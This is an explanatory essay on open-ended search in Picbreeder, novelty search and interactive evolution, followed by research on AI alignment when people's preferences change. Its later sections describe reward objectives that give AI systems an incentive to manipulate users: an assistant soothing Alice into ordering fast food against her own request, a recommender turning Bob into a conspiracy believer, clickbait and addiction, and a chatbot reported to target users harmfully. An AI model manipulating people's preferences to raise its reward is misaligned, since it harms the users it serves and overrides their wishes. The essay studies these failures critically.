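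Secretan and colleagues also looked at 763 top-rated images, which had at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more. Most of these images' parents were not top-rated. This fits Stanley's argument, because a user who branched only from top-rated images would have missed most of the later successes.

This finding is less striking than it sounds because only about one image in ten was top-rated. Top-rated images had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for images in general. The 763 top-rated images therefore had about 280 top-rated children, more than a third of all top-rated images. A high rating was a useful but incomplete sign that an image would lead to another top-rated one. It may also have been partly self-fulfilling. The front page displayed top-rated images, and about four times as many users branched from them as from the average image, so they had more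 chances to produce a successful child.

Branching let people build more complicated images than they could have managed alone, but other users didn't necessarily like those images more. The correlation between the total number of generations in an image's ancestry and the image's average rating was only 0.088.

Secretan and colleagues didn't count sessions that users abandoned, so we can't tell how often people followed their interests without success. The researchers contributed 827 of the images, and one enthusiast published over 2,500, about a third of the total. The archive records what a fairly small group produced when it succeeded, and it can't show what the same people would have produced with fixed goals.

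### Trying to breed the same images on purpose

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested what happens when the goal is fixed. They took six images that Picbreeder had produced and set each one as the target for an automated search. The search used the same kind of network and the same algorithm as the website, so an inability to represent the image could not explain a failure. A program replaced the human selector and favoured the candidates that most resembled the target.

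To measure resemblance, the program compared the brightness of every point in a grid of 128 by 128, and also the differences in brightness between neighbouring points. If c is one of these values in the candidate and t is the matching value in the target, their mismatch was:

d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

The mismatch is 0 for identical values and approaches 1 as they move apart. The program averaged the mismatches into an overall error, E, and gave the candidate a score of 1 − E². Woolley and Stanley counted a run as successful if it produced an image that scored above 0.75. They did 20 runs for each target, each with 150 candidates per generation and up to 30,000 generations.

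| Target | Generations to the original | Successful runs (of 20) | Mean generations in successful runs | Connections in original network | Mean connections in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

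The users whose choices led to the skull needed 74 generations of 15 images, or about 1,100 images. A full automated run went through 4.5 million candidates, but none of the 20 runs came close to the skull. Perhaps more surprisingly, the search also never found the warp, a simple image that had taken five generations to breed.

The ancestors of the original images show why. The skull's ancestors included shapes like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The images in the eye's lineage looked nothing like an eye for about the first seven generations. Users kept these images because they liked them, and some had features that later proved useful, such as symmetry. A search for a skull will score a dish lower than a shapeless image with a dark patch roughly where an eye socket should be, because the shapeless image matches more of the target's points.

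The next improvement might be a patch on the other side, and then a lighter area between them. Each change raises the score a little and adds another piece to the network. The program ends up with separate patches that no small change can turn into a symmetrical image. Researchers call a search problem deceptive when improving the score leads away from the solution. Even the successful runs had a version of this problem, since their networks for the two simplest targets had about four times as many connections as the originals.

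Woolley and Stanley's experiment compares finding some interesting image, as the human users did, with finding one particular image, which is harder for anybody. The skull became a target only after someone had found it. Seventy-four generations is the length of the one route that happened to lead there, so it isn't a measure of how long people would take to breed a skull if they tried. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed that skull again from scratch.

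They accept this and argue that researchers should judge a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things. They point out that natural evolution has never produced the same organism twice in separate lineages, and nobody considers this a failure. This is a good defence of Picbreeder as a way to explore, but it is less helpful to someone who needs a particular image, such as a skull. Most people who use an AI system want something fairly specific.

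### Reaching the targets by other methods

One objection is that the program measured resemblance crudely. Two images can look alike to a person and still differ at most points, for instance if one is slightly shifted. Woolley and Stanley expected this objection and argued that a better measure would make things worse, because the more accurately a program distinguishes a dish from a skull, the more firmly it will reject the dish.

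They also checked whether their measure could guide a search. They gave the program the correct network layout for the simplest target, so it only had to adjust five connection strengths. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, taking a median of 135 generations. The measure worked when the layout was already in place, and the difficulty was finding the layout.

In *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, Dean and Cheney later tried a measure closer to human judgement, which compares the features that an image-recognition network detects in two images. They used five targets, four of them from Picbreeder, and ran each method 40 times. With a point-by-point measure, the standard algorithm got stuck on simple, blurry images. With the new measure, it usually found the right general shape but little detail. This counts against the claim that a better measure could only do harm.

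Most of the remaining improvement came from changing how the program searched. Dean and Cheney added backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each connection to reduce the error, and gave the networks extra wave patterns as inputs. Together, these changes raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match.

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, searched for a fixed target without discarding every image that didn't resemble it. A quality diversity algorithm sorts candidates into many categories by appearance and keeps good ones in each. If the target is a skull, an image of a dish can survive as the best of the dish-like images even if it looks little like a skull. Gaier and colleagues found that this method far outperformed ordinary objective-based search at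 matching images that users had bred. The result supports Stanley's view that keeping stepping stones is valuable, but it also shows that a search can keep them while pursuing a fixed target.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Stanley and Lehman, went further in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) and reproduced the skull exactly. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, and gave the program the correct colour for each point. So a fixed target doesn't make the skull unreachable. But they relied on the original discovery for the network's layout. They rearranged the evolved network into regular layers, reset its connection strengths to random values and trained it. When they used the network's original irregular layout, training failed.

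The two skulls looked the same, but the networks that produced them were very different. In the bred network, symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate parts controlled features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one connection could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, symmetry appeared only at the final layer, and changing a connection distorted the image in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation.

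This difference matters because Picbreeder's users build on each other's images. A user who branched from the bred skull would see a range of other skulls and faces, while branching from the trained copy would produce mostly damaged images. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a follow-up study, attributes the bred networks' organisation to human selection, which favours networks whose variations people find compelling. Training a network only to match a target does not take into account what else the network could produce.

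Kumar and colleagues examined only three images in depth, including the skull, which is too few to show that every fixed goal has this effect. They don't attribute the effect to gradient descent itself, and suggest that a novelty-seeking version might produce better-organised networks. Their result supports a narrower but more defensible claim for Stanley than the 2011 experiment seemed to offer. A program can copy a known discovery by aiming at it, but the copy may be a worse starting point for the next one. None of these methods addresses how people find an image like the skull without first having the idea of breeding it.

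### Keeping the goal but ignoring it on the way

The car gave Stanley the idea for novelty search, which he developed with Lehman. Novelty search has no target and selects whatever differs most from what it has already produced. They tested it on simulated robots that had to find their way out of a maze. Robots rewarded for finishing close to the exit tend to end up in the dead ends nearest to it, because leaving a dead end means moving further away from the exit. Novelty search rewards robots for finishing somewhere new, so once they have filled the dead ends, only those that go elsewhere score well.

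Novelty search can get lost when there are too many ways to be different. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2013) therefore put a person in charge of the search. The user looked at the paths 12 robots took through a maze and selected the promising ones. She could then ask for ordinary offspring, a burst of novelty search starting from her selection, or an automatic search that rewarded getting closer to the exit. Six people who knew evolutionary algorithms each solved two mazes five times.

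| Method | Robots tested, medium maze | Robots tested, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Person with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Reward for progress along the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Reward for closeness to the exit | 55,066 | solved in only 4 of 30 runs |

The figures are averages over 30 runs. The users made about 30 selections per run and finished the medium maze in about five minutes. They used novelty search roughly half the time and the automatic search for the exit least often, usually leaving most of the exploring to novelty search.

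Being able to see the whole maze doesn't seem to fully explain people's advantage. Woolley and Stanley also ran an automated search that rewarded robots for reaching waypoints along the correct route (third row of the table), and it still needed over three times as many robots as the people did. Woolley and Stanley think people also noticed subtler things, such as a robot that took a pointless loop to reach the right place.

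These users never changed their goal. They wanted a robot that reached the exit, and they got one by not requiring every step to look like progress. The experiment therefore supports only one half of Stanley's argument, that judging intermediate results by their closeness to the goal can be a mistake even when the goal is right. The failed attempts to breed the skull also support this half. The evidence for the other half, that people should let the goal itself change, comes mostly from the car and other lineages like it. Woolley and Stanley expected a person's selection criteria to change during a session, but they didn't measure whether this happened.

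A reward model trained on the maze users' selections could learn the wrong preferences from them, just as it would from the choice of a round shape that might evolve into a face. Adding dates to the data wouldn't help, because the users' goal stayed the same.

Other researchers have tried to automate the changes of goal. *Inspiration-Triggered Search* (2016) proposes a search without a fixed objective, modelled on how Picbreeder's users moved from one stepping stone to the next. Kumar and colleagues cite several later algorithms that benefited from "goal switching", in which a program working on one problem can switch to another when it happens to find a promising start. Their example from Picbreeder is a user who is breeding an egg, sees a teapot, and pursues that instead.

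### Engineers who revise the problem

Engineers have a version of this argument that doesn't depend on art or chance. Early in a design, they often don't know what to ask for. Parmee's *Improving problem definition through interactive evolutionary computation* (2002) compares them to a family looking for a house in a new city. The family starts with a maximum price, a preferred district and a list of features. On the way to see a house, they drive through an area they had never heard of and like it. Nothing in their price range has everything they want, so they give up the guest bedroom or decide they can pay a little more. They may end up happy with a house quite different from the one they first imagined.

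Parmee had seen the drawbacks of fixing preferences in advance. In an earlier project, he and his colleagues had worked with Rolls-Royce engineers to turn the engineers' judgements about turbine cooling holes into rules, which a program used to rate designs for qualities such as ease of manufacture. The ratings were useful, but the engineers couldn't easily change the rules as they learned more. Parmee thought the system would be most useful for routine work, where people already understand the problem well.

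His later system let engineers change the problem as they went. One example used a simplified model of a military aircraft from BAE Systems, with nine adjustable variables and up to 13 measures of performance. The program searched for groups of good designs and plotted them for the engineer. Some designs had both a good turn rate and a long range, but none of these also met the standard for excess power, the power the aircraft has to spare for climbing or accelerating.

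The engineer could then lower the standard for excess power until the three groups overlapped. Parmee notes that this amounts to making excess power less important. An engineer's priorities at the end of such a session depend partly on what the program has shown her is possible. Someone who modelled her priorities from her first answers would be optimising for a combination that doesn't exist.

This is a more practical reason to let goals change than Stanley's. The engineer has learned that her original request was impossible, or that a small sacrifice would bring a large gain, rather than coming across something delightful that she never wanted. Parmee reports that practising engineers supported the approach, but he doesn't compare it with one that holds the objectives fixed, so we can't tell from his examples how much better the resulting designs were.

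*Fitness Interpolation in Interactive Genetic Algorithms*, by Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, reports user studies with less encouraging results. In the first, three people evolved the layout and colours of a set of buttons. They could choose a new favourite at intervals, and they did change it when these opportunities were frequent. In the second, 20 people designed floorplans for an apartment with two bedrooms and one bathroom, which had to be close to the bedrooms and far from the kitchen. Each person made one plan alone and another while seeing three other people's plans, which they could copy into their own session and develop further, much like branching in Picbreeder.

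Participants found it easier to work with other people's plans in view. They rated the resulting designs as slightly more revolutionary and original, but their ratings on the other measures showed no statistically significant difference. Many participants searched the first one or two generations for a plan that met the requirements and then stopped, even when the apartment looked uninhabitable. Quiroz and colleagues suggest that the system did too little to encourage exploration and that people had no incentive to find a better plan.

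The floorplan study is weak evidence about whether people revise a problem, because the researchers set the requirements and participants couldn't add new kinds of design choice. It does suggest that seeing alternatives isn't enough to make people change their goals. Stanley was playing with his own website and could breed whatever he liked, while these participants had a list of requirements to meet and a natural point to stop. Paid workers who compare outputs under written instructions are in much the same position, so their data may contain few of the goal changes that Stanley values.

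## The case against rewarding a system for changing what people want

Picbreeder's program worked the same way whether Stanley wanted an alien or a car. But a system trained to score well on people's judgements can raise its score either by giving people more of what they want or by changing what they want to something easier to provide.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that common training methods may reward a system for changing what people want. They imagine a woman, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any requests she later makes for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her and helps her order fast food. Alice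 ends up content, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

### A decision process in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the chance that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the horizon, the number of steps included in the total.

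Carroll and colleagues add a person whose judgements can change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person.
- A, the actions available to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

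A person's cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. A new goal, a new taste, new knowledge or tiredness can therefore change θ. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because existing methods of learning a reward can't reliably separate these influences. Informally, they take R_θ to be the reward that the best available method would learn from the person in state θ.

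The same step can have several scores, because people can judge a situation differently from how they would while in it. A sober woman may not want anyone to give her the car keys when she is drunk, even though she knows she will ask for them. Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

A developer could try to avoid the new formalism by treating the person's cognitive state as one more fact about the world, but would still have to decide which version of the person scores each step. The most obvious choice is the version that exists at that step, and Carroll and colleagues use the example of a man called Bob to show what can go wrong with it.

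### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original outlook, or leaves him there. His scores are as follows:

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | +100 |

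Suppose the system's reward at each step is the score Bob gives at that moment. When it first shows him the theories, he still has his original outlook, so he gives −100. By the second step he is a believer and gives +100, which brings the total to zero. The third step adds another +100, so the system now has more reward than if it had left him alone.

| Steps | Total for always showing the theories | Total for doing nothing |
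|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over those three steps, the original Bob would give −300 to a system that always showed him the theories and +30 to one that did nothing. Bob the believer would give them +300 and −300. No policy is best for both, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

### Judging each moment by the preferences of that moment

Carroll and colleagues call this way of adding up Bob's scores the real-time reward objective:

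U_RT = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The subscript on θ changes at every step, so the person scores each step with the preferences she has by then. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning work roughly like this, because they count each click when it happens, and the click reflects the user's preferences at that time. A chatbot trained to get as many thumbs-ups as possible over a whole conversation would be similar.

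The objective sounds reasonable, since the person at each moment is the one living through it. Someone might even say that if Bob really enjoys being a believer that much, the system has done him a favour. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes +100 from the believer is worth as much as +100 from the original Bob. The original Bob could try to protect himself by reporting a much lower score for the first step, but the believer could respond by reporting higher scores, and so on forever.

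The paper also gives an example that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of conspiracy theories. A person in her original state rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. Once influenced, she rates being left alone 25 and being influenced again 20. Both versions of her prefer to be left alone, by the same margin. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, but influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gets a higher total by making her give higher ratings, although neither version of her wants it to. This seems a more serious problem for the real-time objective than Bob's case, because here the two versions agree.

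### Judging everything by the initial preferences

The initial reward objective uses the person's first cognitive state throughout:

U_IR = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₀(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

On one interpretation, this happens when a developer learns a reward model and then trains a system against it without collecting new judgements. The match with both objectives is approximate and assumes, among other things, that the system can identify which cognitive state a person is in. Carroll and colleagues also consider standard RLHF for chatbots closer to two of the six other objectives they compare.

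The initial objective removes only part of the problem. Bob's later opinions don't count, so the system gains nothing by changing them and leaves the original Bob alone. But if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the developer learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing them to him. If he later stops believing them by chance, the system will try to turn him back into a believer, whatever he now wants.

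Lock-in means holding people to the preferences they had when the reward was learned. Carroll and colleagues adapt the term from discussions of whether advanced AI could freeze a whole society's values, and apply it to one person using one system. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences at a time when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the reward model from time to time may not help, because someone the system has kept in the same state may express the same preferences again.

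The initial objective can also move people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but once he lives as a poet, he hates it.

The best policy by his initial preferences is to make him a poet and keep him one. Once he is a poet, he scores each step of that life −10, but the objective ignores his new score. The system satisfies his original ambition by turning him into someone who no longer shares it. Carroll and colleagues point out that his score could be arbitrarily low, because nothing in the objective limits how miserable he can become. A system that could not respond to his misery however bad it got is hard to defend, though some people will still side with the younger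 man because they think achievement matters more than happiness.

Each objective works acceptably in the case where the other fails. Under the real-time objective, the system leaves the would-be poet alone, and under the initial objective, it leaves the original Bob alone. But a developer who has to choose one objective for an open-ended system can't choose case by case.

### Influence and the incentive to influence

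To say that a system changed someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy, π, with an inaction policy, π_noop, which always does nothing. The person may change under inaction too, and they call this her natural reward evolution. A policy influences her if it changes the probabilities of the paths her cognitive state could take:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop)

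Lock-in counts as influence if the person would otherwise have changed. Bob the believer would return to his original outlook if the system did nothing, so keeping him a believer influences him even though his views stay the same.

An objective creates an incentive to influence a person when every policy that is best by that objective influences her. Whether a particular system influences her is a separate question. With a horizon of two steps, a system that shows Bob conspiracy theories influences him, but the real-time objective gives it no incentive to, because doing nothing earns 20 and showing them earns zero. The system might show them anyway because it was badly trained. If doing nothing also earned zero, there would still be no incentive, because doing nothing would tie for the best policy and it doesn't influence Bob.

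A system can influence what people want without being rewarded for it. Picbreeder's images led Stanley to want a picture of a car, so the site influenced him, at least compared with showing him nothing. But the program had no score that could increase because his goal changed.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a kind of lock-in that needs no incentive either. In its simulations, every user has a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of the user's values. The estimate moves towards the user's current values at a rate λ. Because people rely on their assistants, the estimate also pulls the user's values towards it, with strength α. The user also learns from experience, at a rate w, which values suit her changing circumstances.

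If circumstances change at a steady speed v, and we ignore social influence and random variation, their equations give a simple result for how far the user's values end up behind her circumstances:

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Without an assistant, the lag would be v / w. An assistant that updates as fast as it pulls her doubles the lag, and one that updates at a tenth of the rate at which it pulls her makes the lag 11 times as large. The assistant holds her back because its picture of her is out of date and she trusts it, even though nobody rewards it for doing so.

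Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt to their users over time, which is also the aim of the methods that discount old comparisons. However, their model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values and that some set of values suits each situation best. It shows what would follow from such a pull, but it can't show how strong the pull is in real life.

Carroll and colleagues' definition of an incentive is broader than some earlier ones because it includes side effects. Other researchers ask whether a system could do better if it could set the person's preferences directly. The poet's assistant has no incentive to change him by that test, since his later opinions don't affect its score, but it does have one under Carroll and colleagues' definition, because every best policy makes him a poet and being a poet changes him. An incentive in their sense therefore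 describes an objective and its best policies, and doesn't show that a system is trying to change anyone.

### Why changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem

Bob's case suggests that stopping the system from looking three steps ahead would be an easy fix. A theorem by Carroll and colleagues seems to support this. It assumes that a person has two cognitive states, that the system can move her from the first to the second but not back, and that chance plays no part. Let r₁ be the best long-run average reward per step that the system can get without changing her, and r₂ an average it can get once she has changed, both measured by the real-time objective. If r₂ is higher than r₁, every optimal policy changes her when the horizon is long enough.

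The proof works because changing her loses a limited amount of reward, while the gain recurs at every step. Bob doesn't quite meet the proof's conditions, since he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic is similar. Showing him the theories puts the system 110 points behind after one step, and it then makes up 90 points per step. Even if his original objection were ten times as strong, at −1,000, influencing him would yield a higher total reward from the thirteenth step.

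Developers often make later rewards count for less. With the original numbers, if each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before and there is no final step, influencing Bob yields a higher total reward whenever that fraction is above 0.55.

The theorem applies only when changing a person would raise the scores they give in the long run, and it describes the best policy, which training may never produce. It therefore doesn't show that every long-horizon system will manipulate people.

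A short horizon rules out some kinds of influence. A system trained on 10-step episodes can't carry out a 20-step plan during training. But other kinds need only one step. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, where a misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations.

Suppose a trusting user rates clickbait 3 and ordinary news 2, but rates anything shown right after clickbait 0 because the clickbait disappointed her. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait. If it plans two steps ahead, clickbait followed by news scores 3 and two rounds of news score 4. The best plan is news followed by clickbait, which scores 5 because the system ignores everything after the second step. A system that makes a new two-step plan after every step would keep postponing the clickbait and never show it.

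YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that a longer horizon may also let a recommender discover how to make people addicted, which takes time to increase its reward. In one example they constructed, a system that influences a person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as the benefit wears off. Leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. To choose a safe horizon, a developer would need to know how the rewards from each possible kind of influence change over time.

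It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively optimizing. A recommender may choose only the next video, but pick the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, as YouTube's did in 2016. Those predictions depend on what the recommender will show later in the session. Each time the developer deploys it and retrains it on the results, the predictions reflect its latest behaviour. Carroll and colleagues show that repeating this process leads to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning if the predictions are accurate enough and users respond in a stable way. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly in practice.

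### Objections to the argument

Inaction is easy to define for Bob but much harder for a real product. An image generator that does nothing shows no images, so it isn't a useful baseline. Researchers who study social media have compared recommendation algorithms with a feed in date order, random recommendations and no platform at all, and these comparisons can give different results. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, a system that showed ordinary news would count as influencing people.

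Kanwal and Tran (2026) note in *Constructive Alignment* that even asking people what they want can shape the answer. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. So there may be no neutral way to measure someone's preferences, let alone to say how they would have developed without the system.

Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define, and say that developers should be especially cautious about influence when they can't define it clearly. The objection weakens their definitions more than their main argument. We can add up Bob's scores without deciding which action counts as inaction, and the real-time objective still favours making him a believer.

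Another objection is that the examples are tiny and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers. They present the examples as proofs that each objective can fail, and one case is enough to prove that. They also describe a somewhat more realistic case, based on the cooking game Overcooked, in which a robot and a person make soup together. The person comes to enjoy whichever job she does more often. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who loves handling onions has more chances to be happy. A robot with the real-time objective could block her way to the plates until she gave up and started carrying onions. If she began by preferring plates, a robot with the initial objective might stop her from ever trying onions, in case she liked them. Carroll and colleagues inferred these behaviours by reasoning about the game rather than observing them in an experiment.

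Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system has full information about the person's scores in every cognitive state and how she moves between them. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because even full information doesn't settle which preferences to satisfy. That is true of the ethical question, but the assumption makes the examples weaker evidence about actual systems, which have to learn by trial and error that influencing people increases reward. There is some evidence that they can learn this. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on later research, Carroll (2024) reports that a chatbot trained with thumbs-ups as a reward went on to target particular users with harmful behaviour.

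The most important objection is that people often want to be influenced. A student hopes that a course will change what she finds interesting, and people go to therapy to change. Stanley was delighted that he had stopped wanting pictures of aliens. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies deliberately shape preferences through moral education and public health campaigns, and they consider influence on preferences neither bad in itself nor avoidable.

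Carroll and colleagues agree that influence can be the main benefit of a system, and they show why it is hard to reward only the good kind. In another of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. Once energised, she rates a nudge +100, even one she receives while tired, and being left alone −100.

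These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the two processes are mathematically identical. Many people would want the system to influence Diana but not Bob, but any objective that uses only the scores and probabilities must treat the two cases alike. A developer could handle them separately by hand, but that isn't realistic for a general-purpose assistant, which might influence people's hobbies, politics and diets.

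Kanwal and Tran propose letting systems influence people within limits. Their model separates a person's beliefs from her preferences, which Carroll and colleagues combine in one cognitive state. It also separates the AI's choice of action from the designers' choice of how the product presents it. If users of an image generator drifted towards faces, this would help researchers tell the effect of the system's training from the effect of, say, always putting faces at the top of the screen.

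In this model, the system tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being over time, subject to constraints on how it may change her. A constraint might limit how far it shifts her preferences, or stop it from setting her short-term wants against her long-term values. Kanwal and Tran describe this as a starting point rather than a complete theory. The system would have to infer both beliefs and preferences from behaviour.

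Limiting the size of a change would not distinguish Bob from Diana, because their scores change by the same amount. Kanwal and Tran also want changes to rest on accurate beliefs and people to endorse them on reflection. The first requirement could distinguish the two cases, since Bob's new preferences depend on false beliefs and Diana's need not. Requiring endorsement alone helps less, because Bob, while he still holds those beliefs, would endorse his change too.

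## Does taste change during selection, or only what the selector has seen?

Bob's scores change when he becomes a believer because Carroll and colleagues wrote the example that way. With real people, we have to infer a change of preference from what they choose, and a new choice doesn't always mean a new taste. Stanley's switch from aliens to a car has at least three explanations:

- His taste stayed the same, and he came across something new. He might have preferred a car to yet another alien all along, if anyone had offered him one.
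- The image changed hands. Another user liked aliens, and Stanley took over with a taste of his own. A lineage can move from one subject to another without anybody changing their mind.
- Breeding aliens changed his taste, so he came to rank car-like shapes higher than he would have before.

A different user taking over an image may explain many shifts on Picbreeder, but not what happened within Stanley's session. Even a complete log of Stanley's clicks would be consistent with both a fixed taste and a changed one, because it would record his choices but not his intentions.

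### A new favourite without a new taste

Suppose a selector scores each image by adding a novelty bonus to its appeal, which is how much she likes that kind of picture. The bonus is at most 2.5 points and shrinks to zero as she sees more pictures of that kind. After many rounds of alien faces, another one scores 6 + 0 = 6. A car-like shape appeals to her less, but it is new, so it scores 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 and she picks it.

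She then takes a break long enough for faces to feel fresh again. If her taste hasn't changed, she goes back to faces. If breeding images has changed it, for example by swapping the appeal of faces and cars, she stays with cars.

| | Alien face | Car-like shape | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the session | 6 + 0 = 6 | 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 | Car |
| After the break, same taste | 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 | 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 | Face |
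| After the break, changed taste | 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 | 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 | Car |

A single choice after the break wouldn't show whether the selector's taste has changed, because people sometimes choose the option they like less. If the Bradley-Terry formula applies to these scores, a selector whose taste hasn't changed will still pick the car 12% of the time. But she will pick it three times in a row less than 1% of the time, while a selector whose taste has changed will do so 68% of the time.

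This test would miss a change in how much she values novelty. If novelty came to matter twice as much to her, the face would still win by two points after the break, because both pictures would be equally new. To detect the change, researchers would have to ask her to choose between a new picture and a familiar one.

A reward model trained on her choices late in the session would score cars above faces. A system trained on it would offer her cars the next day, when she would rather have faces. Discounting her older choices would make this mistake more likely, as it would whenever people return to their earlier choices.

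### Fixed tastes and tastes made on the spot

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Stigler and Becker took the idea of fixed taste much further than this example does, treating tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. They give the example of a person who listens to a lot of good music and comes to want more of it. They argue that her taste is the same but she has become better at appreciating music, so an hour of listening now gives her more of something she always valued. Similarly, someone who breeds images for weeks may become better at noticing what a shape could turn into.

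The best argument for assuming that taste is fixed is that a change in taste can explain any behaviour after the fact. Researchers who assume a fixed taste have to find out what else changed, which can lead to testable predictions, such as that someone who stopped choosing faces will choose them again after a break.

Economists, like developers of reward models, need preferences to be somewhat stable to predict future choices from past ones, as Alós-Ferrer and Granic point out in *Does choice change preferences?* (2021). They also describe preference discovery, the theory that people have true tastes but discover them only through experience. If this theory is right, a selector's later choices are better evidence of her taste than her first ones, even though her taste never changed.

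The psychologist Paul Slovic took nearly the opposite view in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). According to the summary in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), people build a preference when someone asks for one, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. Some of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher on a numerical scale.

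In *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012) review a set of experiments in which people working through a decision came to value the features of the option they chose more, and those of the option they rejected less. In another set, the most important feature counted for more when people chose between options than when they adjusted one option until it was worth as much as the other. So a selector may rank images somewhat differently when she clicks on her favourite than she would if she rated all 15.

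If Slovic is right, Stanley may have had no opinion about blurry cars until he saw one, so it may be a mistake to ask whether his taste for cars changed. But preference reversals and framing effects are also compatible with a person who has firm likes and dislikes and works out the close calls as they come up, so they don't show that people construct every preference from nothing.

### Rewriting the criteria while grading

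In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed people revising their standards as they judged a language model's outputs. They asked nine practitioners to try EvalGen, a tool they had built to help developers write automatic checks for such outputs. In the main task, a model had extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria for a good output, often starting from the tool's suggestions, and graded some outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then kept the checks that agreed best with their grades.

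Shankar and colleagues call the changes that grading caused "criteria drift" and describe two kinds. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after they saw a new type of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to accept those in which most entities were proper nouns.

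Another participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag and sometimes gave only the name inside it, and began to wonder which was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

Adding a criterion fits a fixed taste well. People who have never seen a mistake can't list it in advance, but they may have disliked it all along. Relaxing the rule about proper nouns looks more like a real change, because the same output would now get a different grade. But the two participants may have been like Parmee's engineer, who lowers a standard when she learns that no design can meet it. Their idea of a perfect output may not have changed.

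One participant mentioned twice giving a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. People who remember their old answers may repeat them after changing their minds, so stored judgements may understate how much their opinions have drifted.

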